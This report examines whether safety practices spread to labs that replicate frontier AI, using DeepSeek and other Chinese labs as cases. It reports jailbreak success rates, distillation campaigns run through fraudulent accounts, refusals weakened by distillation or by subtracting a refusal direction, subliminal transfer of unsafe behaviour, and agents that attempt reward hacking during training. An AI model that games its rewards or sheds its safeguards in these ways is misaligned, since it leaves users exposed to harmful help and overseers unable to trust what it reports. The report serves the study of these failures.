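# Whether safety practices spread when new labs replicate frontier AI

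## What is replicated, and how to tell whether safety practices came with it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. Until about 2024, a handful of companies built nearly all of them. People at those companies also wrote the first rules for handling the risks, which covered what to test before a release, which requests a model should refuse, and when to hold a model back. These companies, chiefly OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, are the originating labs. Other developers, the replicating labs, now reach similar capability within months. They can do so without adopting the safety practices. For example, a lab can match a rival's scores in mathematics or programming without testing whether its model would help someone attack a power grid.

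### The labs and the size of the lag

Most of the labs that have come closest to replicating frontier AI are Chinese. DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, became known worldwide in January 2025 with R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) makes the GLM models, Moonshot AI makes Kimi, and MiniMax is another startup of the same generation. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, are large technology firms with other businesses besides AI. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly. They also found that a lab's strategy depends on its size. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are short of computing power and focus on a single flagship model, while Alibaba can maintain a family of models. A lab short of computing power presumably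 has less available for safety testing too, though Meinhardt and colleagues did not measure that.

Four labs outside China serve as comparisons: Mistral in France, xAI in the United States, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Naver in South Korea. They help distinguish habits particular to Chinese labs from those common among new labs or labs that give their models away. All four, like Z.ai, signed the safety commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

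The best recent estimates of the lag cover open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download, run and modify. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the release of each model's weights and the first day a publicly available proprietary model had scored as high. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The overall lag was therefore about three months, but this figure depends on the date. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its launch. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind in December, so the best Chinese lab was well ahead of the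 best American one on this measure.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used a different index and found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Its October 2025 estimate was about three months, according to *Open-weight models*, the group's running list of findings.

The gap is larger for cyberattack skills. Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed frontier. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, estimated a gap of four to seven months for two earlier models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It put the gap at six to ten months through most of 2025.

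These figures are an imperfect proxy because they count Amazon, which is not new to the industry, and leave out xAI's closed models. Raschka adds that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true distance from the frontier longer than the public one. Still, the proxy is good for the leading Chinese labs because they mostly publish their weights.

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare with the best closed models before attackers get the same skills without the same safeguards. How much the end of that period matters depends on whether safeguards spread with the capability. Researchers at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, judged that GLM-5.3 came without meaningful safeguards (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

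### What there is to copy

The originating labs' most elaborate safety practice is the frontier safety policy, in which a developer says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and commits in advance to what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic (2023) put the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on 19 September 2023. It was the first major AI company to publish such a policy, as its chief executive told the governments at Bletchley Park that November (Amodei (2023), in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*). The idea came from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit.

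Anthropic's 2023 policy sets "AI safety levels", loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its models of the day at level 2, meaning that they showed early signs of dangerous capabilities, but none reliable enough to matter in practice. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that test whether it can survive and copy itself without human help. The thresholds apply to what the model could do after further training costing up to 1% as much as the original training, so a lab cannot pass by testing a version that nobody has tried hard to improve.

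Each level requires two sets of measures. Deployment measures govern who may use the model and how. At level 3, they include having experts try to get dangerous help from the model before release. Containment measures govern possession of the weights, chiefly through security strong enough that criminals are unlikely to steal them. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if the model became too capable for the measures in place.

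An open-weight lab cannot copy the 2023 scheme unchanged. Roughly half of it covers security against theft, which has no purpose for weights the lab is about to publish, so that half would have to become a rule about whether to publish them.

The template has also kept changing. Williams and Freund, of the research institute GovAI, called version 3.0 the most significant update yet (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic's online version history (2026) lists three more revisions, effective between 29 April and 8 July 2026. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has chapters on industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review. A lab that says it follows the originating labs' approach therefore has to specify which year's version it means.

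The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that most risk management stayed voluntary.

A safety policy needs good tests to work. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can help with severe harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or could escape human control. In one of AISI's evaluations, the model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert around 20 hours, and the score is the average number of steps the model completes over ten runs. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model less than seven months older. The network had no human defenders. AISI also cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan, neither of which an ordinary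 benchmark score would show.

A lab responds to a worrying result with safeguards, which are measures to stop the model from giving harmful help. The developer can train the model to refuse, or it can build protection around the model by filtering requests, watching for misuse and banning users. Protection around the model works only while the developer controls access. AISI points out that once the weights are public, the developer permanently loses this protection, and anyone with the weights can often undo the refusal training too. Releasing the weights is therefore itself an irreversible safety decision.

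### Levels of adoption

"Adopting" a practice can mean anything from a remark in an interview to a cancelled launch. The scale below separates these cases by what an outsider can observe.

| Level | What an outsider can see | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stated concern | A founder or senior scientist names a severe risk in public | Whether anyone at the lab works on it |
| 2. Signed pledge | The lab's name on a joint text | Whether the lab has rules of its own |
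| 3. Published policy | Thresholds, tests and responses in the lab's own document | Whether staff run the tests |
| 4. Published test results | Methods and scores for a named model | Whether a bad score would have stopped anything |
| 5. Changed decision | A release that the lab delayed, narrowed or dropped over a risk | Whether the lab's account is accurate |
| 6. Outside verification | An independent body confirms the tests, safeguards or decision | Whether the next model gets the same care |

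In a hypothetical case, an originating lab releases a model in January of year one and publishes tests of how much it helps with biological weapons, which no one has done before. Lab R, a new lab, matches that model in April and puts the weights online. Its founder calls biological misuse a grave danger at the launch (level 1). In June Lab R signs an industry pledge (level 2). In December it publishes a policy that it will withhold the weights if novices using its model plan laboratory work markedly better than novices using a search engine (level 3). It publishes results from that test with its next model, in July of year two (level 4). In October a successor crosses the threshold, and Lab R offers it only through its own servers (level 5). The following January a government institute repeats the test and gets the same result (level 6).

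The adoption lag is the time between a practice's first use at an originating lab and its first use at a replicating lab. For published biological tests, it was 18 months, from January of year one to July of year two. Lab R's capability lag was only three months, so it had the capability without the practice for 15 months. Other people already have copies of the April weights, which Lab R can no longer change. An observer who counted the June pledge as adoption would have put the adoption lag at five months instead of 18.

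Labs don't necessarily move up the scale in order, and some do more safety work than they disclose. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber skills without publishing the results, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Such unpublished testing earns no credit at level 4. It is also possible to give a developer too much credit. When an institute downloads an open-weight model and tests it, the result describes the model and may reveal very little about what the developer did.

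A lab's safety practices may also come from domestic regulation rather than from other labs. Chinese rules already require a security assessment before many public AI services launch, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that these rules mainly address content and security harms, not catastrophes. Much of that work serves content security, the regulatory aim of keeping illegal or politically forbidden material out of a model's answers. A Chinese lab can therefore test at length and train its model to refuse many requests without having adopted anything from Anthropic or OpenAI. Borrowed thresholds, the same test sets or an explicit citation would be better evidence that a practice spread from one lab to another.

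### Three ideas from the study of organisations

*The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) describes three ways organisations come to resemble one another. Governments or others they depend on may compel them to adopt a practice. They may imitate organisations that look successful when they are unsure what works. They may also grow alike because people with the same training and professional networks carry the same ideas of good work between employers. A practice can spread in any of these ways without making organisations more effective. If compulsion drives copying among replicating labs, each will follow the regulator or customer it cannot do without. A Chinese lab would then put content security first and follow foreign safety rules only as far as it needs foreign markets. If imitation drives copying, labs will quickly adopt whatever seems to explain the leaders' success,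 which would favour training methods over promises to pause. If shared professions drive copying, evaluation techniques will spread among researchers who read the same papers, perhaps before any manager has decided to adopt them.

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) explains why copying may stop at the surface. Organisations adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, and keep those structures separate from daily work when the two conflict, which is called decoupling. This can happen without deceit, because people inside assume in good faith that colleagues are doing their part, goals stay vague, and inspection becomes ceremonial. The theory predicts that replicating labs will cluster at levels 2 and 3, with little above that, especially where a safety rule would delay a launch and no outsider checks. Writing a policy also takes less effort than carrying it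 out. Amodei reported spending 10–20% of his time for three months on Anthropic's first policy, which is a lot for a chief executive but little compared with the hiring in security and testing that the policy then required. A latecomer can copy the text with even less effort. Originating labs can decouple too, so evidence at levels 4 to 6 matters for them as well.

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes how norms spread among states, and it applies loosely but usefully to companies. A norm begins with entrepreneurs who try to persuade others. If enough states adopt it, it reaches a tipping point and cascades, as the rest adopt it for legitimacy and esteem. Eventually it becomes so habitual that nobody argues about it. Many norms never reach the tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink say it usually takes about a third of states, but they stress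 that some adopters are critical because the norm's purpose fails without them. The Alignment Research Center and Anthropic fit the role of entrepreneurs, and Amodei openly hoped for a "race to the top" among companies and countries. Twelve companies now have frameworks, which could look like the start of a cascade, but the number alone is weak evidence because any lab that publishes near-frontier weights is a critical adopter, since one release without safeguards makes the capability available to everyone.

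Finnemore and Sikkink also expected the states least secure in their standing to embrace new norms most eagerly, which suggests that ambitious new labs would be among the first to sign on to safety norms. But the norm of open release works against this. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, researchers at Chinese labs see open release as a way to win credibility in the global AI community, and a lab that can earn esteem by publishing its weights has less reason to seek it by withholding them.

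## Published methods, model weights and licences

Publication is the easiest way for a safety practice to reach a new lab, because anyone can read a published paper or download published weights without asking the lab that released them. But labs mostly publish what helps other people build models, and that includes only part of what makes a model safe.

### What a technical report teaches

A technical report is the paper a lab releases alongside a new model, and a good one is close to instructions for building the model. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the model family on which DeepSeek built R1. It gives the size of the network, the number of instruction-training examples (1.5 million), the learning rates and the formula used for reinforcement learning. It also includes ablations, which are experiments that remove one component to test whether it mattered. A rival with enough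 computing power can try the same component and use its own benchmark scores to decide whether to keep it.

A lab that copies a better training method gets a better model, but copying a safety practice seldom brings that kind of feedback. If the lab copies a biological-weapons evaluation, it learns either that it may go ahead as planned or that it should hold back a product it has already paid for. We should therefore expect safety methods that also improve the model to spread first, and methods that only cost money to spread late or not at all.

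The distinction isn't perfectly sharp. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek describes a reward for reasoning in one language instead of switching between Chinese and English. The reward slightly lowered coding scores in a trial on a smaller model, but DeepSeek defends it by saying that people prefer text they can read. Still, users notice garbled reasoning at once, whereas they can't tell that a lab skipped a test for cyberattack skills.

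### Constitutional feedback at DeepSeek

DeepSeek-V3 is a clear case of a borrowed safety method, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Constitutional AI* (2022). In the usual approach of the early 2020s, people compared pairs of answers, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and the main model trained to score well with the reward model. *Constitutional AI* instead had a model make the comparisons about harmful content, picking whichever of two answers better fitted a principle from a short list written by people. The aim was to train a harmless assistant without large numbers of human judgements about harmful text.

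The V3 report cites this work, and DeepSeek uses the approach for questions that have no checkable answer. A rule can check the answer to a maths problem, and a compiler can check a program. For a story or a piece of advice, V3 itself judges the answers, and DeepSeek combines several of its judgements by voting. V3's reinforcement learning algorithm compares each answer with a group of answers to the same question. An answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely.

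DeepSeek does not explain how votes become rewards, but each reply's reward might be the share of checks it passes. Suppose the model writes four replies to someone who wants revenge on a neighbour, and the judge checks each reply six times against the principle that advice should be lawful. If the replies pass six, three, three and zero times, their rewards are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.35, so the advantages are roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training then makes the first reply more likely and the last less likely. If the principle were instead that advice should be entertaining, the ranking might reverse without any other change to the method.

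V3 was a competent judge by the standards of 2024. On RewardBench, a test of whether a model prefers the better of two answers, it averaged 87.0, and 89.6 with six votes, against 88.7 for the best Claude model in the comparison. DeepSeek credits the method with a significant gain in "subjective evaluations", meaning the general quality of open-ended answers, but gives no separate figure for harmful answers. DeepSeek clearly adopted the technique, but may have put less weight on the purpose for which Anthropic designed it.

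The V3 report's passage on self-rewarding does not include any constitutional principles. It says only that further "constitutional inputs" can steer the model in whatever direction they describe, which treats the content of the constitution as each lab's choice. Other groups have chosen very differently. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) uses a 75-clause constitution that Huang and colleagues had drawn up from the views of about 1,000 US adults, who contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. A consultation of the American public has no obvious authority over a lab in Hangzhou, and the method does not require the lab to consult anyone.

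The closest thing to a published DeepSeek constitution is a list of 11 safety standards in the R1 supplement. V3 applies them when it reviews conversations in DeepSeek's own chat service. As with a constitution, a model judges answers against written principles, but these principles are used for screening and not necessarily for training. Much of the list would be familiar at any American lab, including the bans on helping with weapons, controlled biochemicals, hacking and self-harm. Another standard, "Local Policies", requires compliance with local laws and regulations. Others forbid glorifying "counter-mainstream culture" and explaining how to get around network restrictions, which in China would include the national firewall. One standard appeals to "universal values". At least part of this content seems to come from the content-security rules that apply to DeepSeek, and not from Anthropic.

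DeepSeek has since taken self-grading further. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the lab dropped its conventional reward models for hard-to-check tasks. The model now grades its own attempts against rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains both its grading and its answering. DeepSeek stresses that this gives robust scores with very little human annotation. That commercial advantage helps explain why the lab kept this method when more expensive practices did not spread to it at all. Self-grading also leaves fewer human judgements to catch an error that the model makes in both its answer and its grading.

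### What papers seldom carry

To run a frontier model safely, a lab also has to monitor for misuse, protect the weights from theft, respond to incidents and give someone the authority to stop a release. Technical reports rarely describe how to do any of this. The V4 report's topics range from network architecture and training infrastructure to tests of Chinese writing and office work, but none of its headings covers these four subjects.

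Labs have good reasons for leaving out their safety practices. Detailing how a lab guards its weights would help thieves, and explaining how it spots misuse would help people evade detection. Much of the rest concerns people rather than models, such as who can overrule the product team just before a launch. The originating labs describe some of these arrangements in their frontier safety policies, but an engineer trying to reproduce a training result doesn't need to read them.

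The R1 supplement is a partial exception. It describes how DeepSeek's chat service checks each user query against a list of keywords, sends flagged conversations to V3 together with the 11 standards, and withdraws the answer if V3 finds a violation. DeepSeek printed the whole review prompt and recommended that others who offer R1 as a service build something similar. A small company could have a rough copy running within days, but it would still need its own keyword list and would have to decide what to do about users who keep trying after an answer is withdrawn.

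### Safety in DeepSeek's papers

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, compared what developers disclosed in early 2025. They found no safety evaluation in the V3 model card. (RewardBench has a safety category, but it measures how well V3 judges other answers, not how V3 behaves.) Alibaba had published a cursory check that an earlier Qwen model refused certain requests. The originating labs had no single standard practice for a newcomer to follow. OpenAI reported results for its o1 model both with and without safeguards, Anthropic tested a version that seldom refuses but did not report how well its safeguards worked, and Google tested only the safeguarded model.

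The *Nature* paper changed DeepSeek's record considerably, because its supplement includes a safety report of about ten pages. The report covers six public benchmarks, 1,120 in-house questions in Chinese and English, a translated version in 50 languages, and a test against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into answering. One benchmark consists of attack data that Anthropic collected, and GPT-4o graded the answers to the in-house questions, so part of this practice clearly came from other labs.

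DeepSeek reported results for its own models with and without the chat service's screening. The jailbreak test combined the in-house questions with templates from a collection of 2,232.

| Model | Unsafe answers, direct questions | Unsafe answers, jailbreaks | Refusals, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 without screening | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with screening | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| V3 without screening | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
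| V3 with screening | 5.3% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |

The first row matters most for replication, because screening is not included with the weights. A person who downloads R1 and uses a jailbreak gets an unsafe answer about six times in seven. R1 also did much worse than V3, although both started from the same base model, so DeepSeek's gains in reasoning did not make R1 more resistant to manipulation. DeepSeek tested Claude and o1 with whatever external protections their developers had added, so their results are not directly comparable with R1's. However, most people use Claude and o1 with those protections in place, while anyone can run R1 without any.

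DeepSeek interprets some of these results too generously. In the supplement, it rates R1 as exceptionally good on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour. The results with screening support that claim, since only 6.6% of R1's answers were unsafe, but without screening 28.9% were, the highest rate of any model in the comparison. DeepSeek also judges that the downloadable R1 has a "moderate" level of safety because it scored about the same as GPT-4o on the 50-language test, but that test did not include the jailbreaks.

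DeepSeek reported both sets of figures, which was more than Google or Anthropic had done in the survey by Bowen and colleagues. It is also close to what Bowen and colleagues had asked for, although they wanted results for a version of the model that refuses nothing, and R1 without screening still has its refusal training. A larger gap is that the safety report doesn't measure how much R1 would add to the abilities of someone planning a biological or cyber attack. All five of its parts concern protection against harmful or biased answers. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a critique of the *Nature* article, lists limited safety evaluations among the article's faults. On the scale of adoption, DeepSeek had reached level 4 for refusal testing but, on the public record, not for dangerous capabilities.

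Peer reviewers seem to deserve some of the credit. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek added clarifications about R1's safety in response to their comments, and one reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, welcomed the precedent. This fits DiMaggio and Powell's idea that shared professional standards can make organisations alike. DeepSeek wanted a paper in a leading journal and met its reviewers' expectations. The benefit was limited because the safety report appeared about eight months after the weights, too late for any result to change the release.

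The V4 report, which had no reviewers, dropped the safety section, as would be expected if reviewers were the main reason for including it. The lab may well have run tests without publishing them, as Zhang and colleagues reported of earlier models, but it published less about safety than before.

Reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted, is a safety problem throughout the series. For V3, DeepSeek trained its reward model on examples that explained the reasoning behind each score, partly to make the scores harder to game. The R1 supplement shows a training run in which the reward for helpfulness kept rising while the model's results on programming problems fell. By September 2026, the concern had shifted to agents, which are models that act on a computer over many steps. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that agents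 frequently attempt reward hacking during training, or crash their environment by accident. DeepSeek runs them in millions of isolated computing environments, called sandboxes, at once and limits what each sandbox's programs may do and which network connections they may open.

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Yan, Luo and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted entirely to this sandbox system. In the trade press, DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek paper says AI agents are learning reward hacking during training* (2026) presents reward hacking as a new challenge for model development. Preventing it is safety work, because an agent that learns to cheat its tests may also cheat its users, and a sandbox that stops cheating can also stop an escape. No lab can skip this work for long, because a model that games its rewards wastes the computing power spent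 on training it. DeepSeek has therefore reported most persistently on the safety problem that most directly harms its own product.

### Licences

A licence can carry a norm more explicitly, by telling users what they may not do. DeepSeek's first model licence, from October 2023, had an attachment that prohibited, among other things, any military use, exploiting or harming minors, spreading falsehoods to hurt others, and fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights. Anyone who passed on the model, or a modified version of it, had to bind the next user to the same restrictions. Much of the wording matches the "responsible AI licences" that BigScience, an open research project, and others had used since 2022. So DeepSeek took this norm from the open-source community rather than from OpenAI or Anthropic, whose leading models nobody could download.

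The V3 weights came out under that licence in December 2024. Less than a month later, DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell the work for any purpose as long as they keep the copyright notice. DeepSeek could have required screening by companies that offer R1 to the public, but the supplement only recommends it. The change appealed to developers, who dislike vague restrictions that their lawyers have to interpret. It removed no technical barrier, because the old licence had none. Some smaller models in the R1 family are still subject to outside terms. DeepSeek built two of them on Llama, Meta's open-weight model family, so Meta's conditions apply to those two.

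Such conditions may not achieve much. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama prohibited military applications and espionage. In November 2024, Pomfret and Pang reported for Reuters that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early Llama model into a tool called ChatBIT. The researchers had described it in a paper that June as a system for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Meta replied that any such use was unauthorised, but it could not recall the weights and had no realistic prospect of suing a Chinese military institute.

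The case shows that a licence will not stop a user whom the courts cannot reach. It is weaker evidence about ordinary companies, which have customers and lawyers and often read the terms. The researchers did not say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service. Three days after the Reuters report, Meta made an exception to its norm against military use, announcing that US defence and national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama.

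## Training on another lab's outputs

A lab can also learn from another lab's model without seeing its weights or training methods. In a technique called distillation, the lab asks that model (the teacher) questions and trains its own model (the student) on the answers. A frontier teacher has had safety training, so the student might learn its cautious behavior along with its capabilities.

### How distillation works

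The lab writes prompts on whatever it wants the student to do better, sends them to the teacher, and saves the answers. It discards bad ones, such as programs that don't run. It then trains the student to predict each remaining answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For a prompt x and an answer made up of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the training loss is

loss = −[log q(y₁ | x) + log q(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log q(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

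where q is the probability that the student gives each token after seeing the prompt and the tokens before it. Training changes the student's weights to lower this number. Suppose the student gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. These multiply to 0.1, and the loss is 2.3. If training raises them to 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5, the loss falls to 1.3, and the student has become almost three times as likely to write what the teacher wrote.

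A lab that runs the teacher on its own computers can also train the student to match the teacher's probabilities. At each position, training minimises the KL divergence, which is the sum of p(v) log[p(v)/q(v)] over every token v in the vocabulary, where p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. It is zero when the two agree. If the teacher gives one word a probability of 70% and another 30%, the student learns both figures, whereas the text contains only the word that was generated. A rival that uses a closed model through its developer's service generally gets only the text.

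Neither loss has a term for safety. Suppose a lab collects a million exchanges on programming, mathematics and logic, with answers that average 1,000 tokens. The teacher refuses 100 requests that look like attempts to write malware, using 50 tokens each time. Refusals then make up 5,000 tokens out of about a billion, or five in every million. The lab would probably remove even those, because it wants working code and the refusals contain none.

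Suppose two versions of the student predict the programming and logic answers equally well, but one refuses nine in ten requests for instructions on making a nerve agent and the other refuses one in ten. The data contain no questions about nerve agents, so both versions have the same loss and training doesn't favour the more cautious one. Training may still change how often the student refuses, because the same weights produce both code and refusals, but any change is a side effect and could go in either direction.

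### Anthropic's accusation and the replies

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models without permission. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. More than 13 million came from MiniMax, more than 3.4 million from Moonshot, and more than 150,000 from DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the labs went through resellers that spread requests over large networks of fake accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

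According to Anthropic, the labs mainly wanted Claude's abilities in programming, tool use and the reasoning that agents need, so their data would have looked much like the million exchanges above. Labs can also have Claude write tasks for reinforcement learning. The student model then trains on those tasks but not on Claude's answers, so it is even less likely to pick up Claude's refusals.

DeepSeek's campaign was small but unusual. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, which could pass on Claude's sense of harm if the rubrics covered it, but Anthropic doesn't say whether they did. DeepSeek also had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid such subjects. This is the only example Anthropic gives of a lab seeking caution from Claude, and its purpose was content security.

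Anthropic concluded that models built this way "are unlikely to retain" Claude's safeguards, but its post offers no experiment to support this. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with all three labs and cites their campaigns as a reason for the chip export controls it favours. In September, it stated without hedging in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that the safeguards "do not transfer". It also described much larger campaigns, including over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba and over 23 million by Moonshot between May and July.

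The same month, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made similar accusations against six Chinese firms in a joint advisory. Their list of what DeepSeek took ranges from legal work to creative writing but doesn't include refusals. The advisory is not reliable in every detail. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August and Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until September.

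None of the three labs had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the February accusations, and they still had not by 20 July, according to the Ukrainian report *Китайці стверджують, що не крали іноземні ШІ технології* (Sizov, 2026). The Chinese government did reply. A commerce ministry spokesperson called the American charges groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral practice that US companies use too, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). Beijing had made a countercharge in July, according to *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quoted several researchers who saw no evidence that Moonshot had distilled K3, and some pointed to the model's own technical innovations.

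Much of the dispute is about permission. Fortune (2026) placed it in a years-old debate over where fraud ends and standard practice begins. Anthropic and the US agencies call distillation legitimate in itself, and DeepSeek openly distilled R1 into smaller models built on Qwen and Llama. But any loss of safeguards would be the same whether or not the teacher model's owner agreed, so experiments with freely available models can test the claim.

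### Refusals after harmless training

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three larger models into smaller ones of the same family, using a standard set of about 15,000 harmless everyday instructions. The students had already had safety training. Distillation gave equal weight to predicting the dataset's reference answers and matching the teacher's probabilities. Budathoki and colleagues then sent the students harmful requests and counted how often they complied. They also trained each student on the reference answers alone.

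| Student | Set of harmful requests | Complied before | Complied after distillation | Complied after training without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 30.9% | 28.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 19.6% | 13.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 30.8% | 31.9% |
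| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.0% | 41.7% |

Every student model complied with harmful requests more often after distillation, even though none had been trained on harmful answers. The teacher model was only part of the cause, since training without one increased compliance slightly more in half the comparisons. Long training on data that answers every question seems to make a model refuse less, whoever wrote the answers.

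The format of the training data also mattered. The figures in the table come from training on data in chat format, which includes markers separating the user's turn from the model's. When Budathoki and colleagues removed the markers, Qwen's HarmBench figure barely changed from its starting value, though Llama's still rose to 29.8%. They also examined the models' "refusal direction", the average difference between a model's internal activations on harmful and on harmless prompts. In Gemma, distillation in chat format roughly halved the separation between harmful and harmless prompts along that direction.

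The student models were small, and Budathoki and colleagues did not test code or mathematics, which the Chinese labs reportedly wanted. A lab can also do its safety training after distillation, in which case the model it releases may not show the erosion.

Safe behaviour includes more than refusing harmful requests. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models on six measures of trustworthiness, and the distilled models did better on some and worse on others. Their toxicity on neutral prompts was close to the baseline, at 20.3% against 17.7%. The rate of stereotyped responses rose from 4.9% to 10.5%. When prompts included examples that encouraged disclosure, the distilled models leaked personal data 49.7% of the time, compared with 96.5% for the baseline.

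The distilled models refused 32% of harmless questions about ethics, while the baseline refused 0.5%. But adversarial harmful prompts failed only about 20% of the time against the distilled models, compared with 80% against the baseline.

One of these models was DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Its teacher, R1, had weak safeguards, so the result is poor evidence about models trained on Claude's outputs. The comparison is also not strictly before-and-after, because DeepSeek built this student on a mathematics model, while Kini and colleagues used the instruction-tuned Qwen as the baseline.

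### Traits that the text does not show

A student model may also pick up traits that no reader could find in its training data. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. A teacher model instructed to love cats continued sequences of random numbers. The researchers threw out any answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a student on the rest. The student became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

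In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a loss of caution passes from teacher to student in a similar way. They weakened refusals in two teacher models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by subtracting part of the refusal direction from their activations. The teachers then answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and student models from the same family trained on the answers. Control students trained on the unmodified teachers' answers to the same prompts.

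The transfer ratio is the student's rate of compliance with harmful requests minus the control student's, divided by the rise in the teacher's rate. At the strongest setting, the Qwen teacher complied with 92 of 100 harmful prompts, up from 4. Its student complied with 60, and the control student with 6. The ratio is therefore (60 − 6) / (92 − 4), or 0.61. For Llama, the ratio was 0.32 at the same setting, but only 0.07 at a milder one where the teacher still complied with 45 prompts. The control students hardly changed, unlike those in the study by Budathoki and colleagues, presumably because each learned from a model very similar to itself.

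*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that agents can also pass unsafe behaviour through filtered data to student agents that act on a computer. The students' rate of unsafe behaviour rose by 34.3 percentage points in one setting, and by 20.0 points over a matched control in another, with large differences between training runs.

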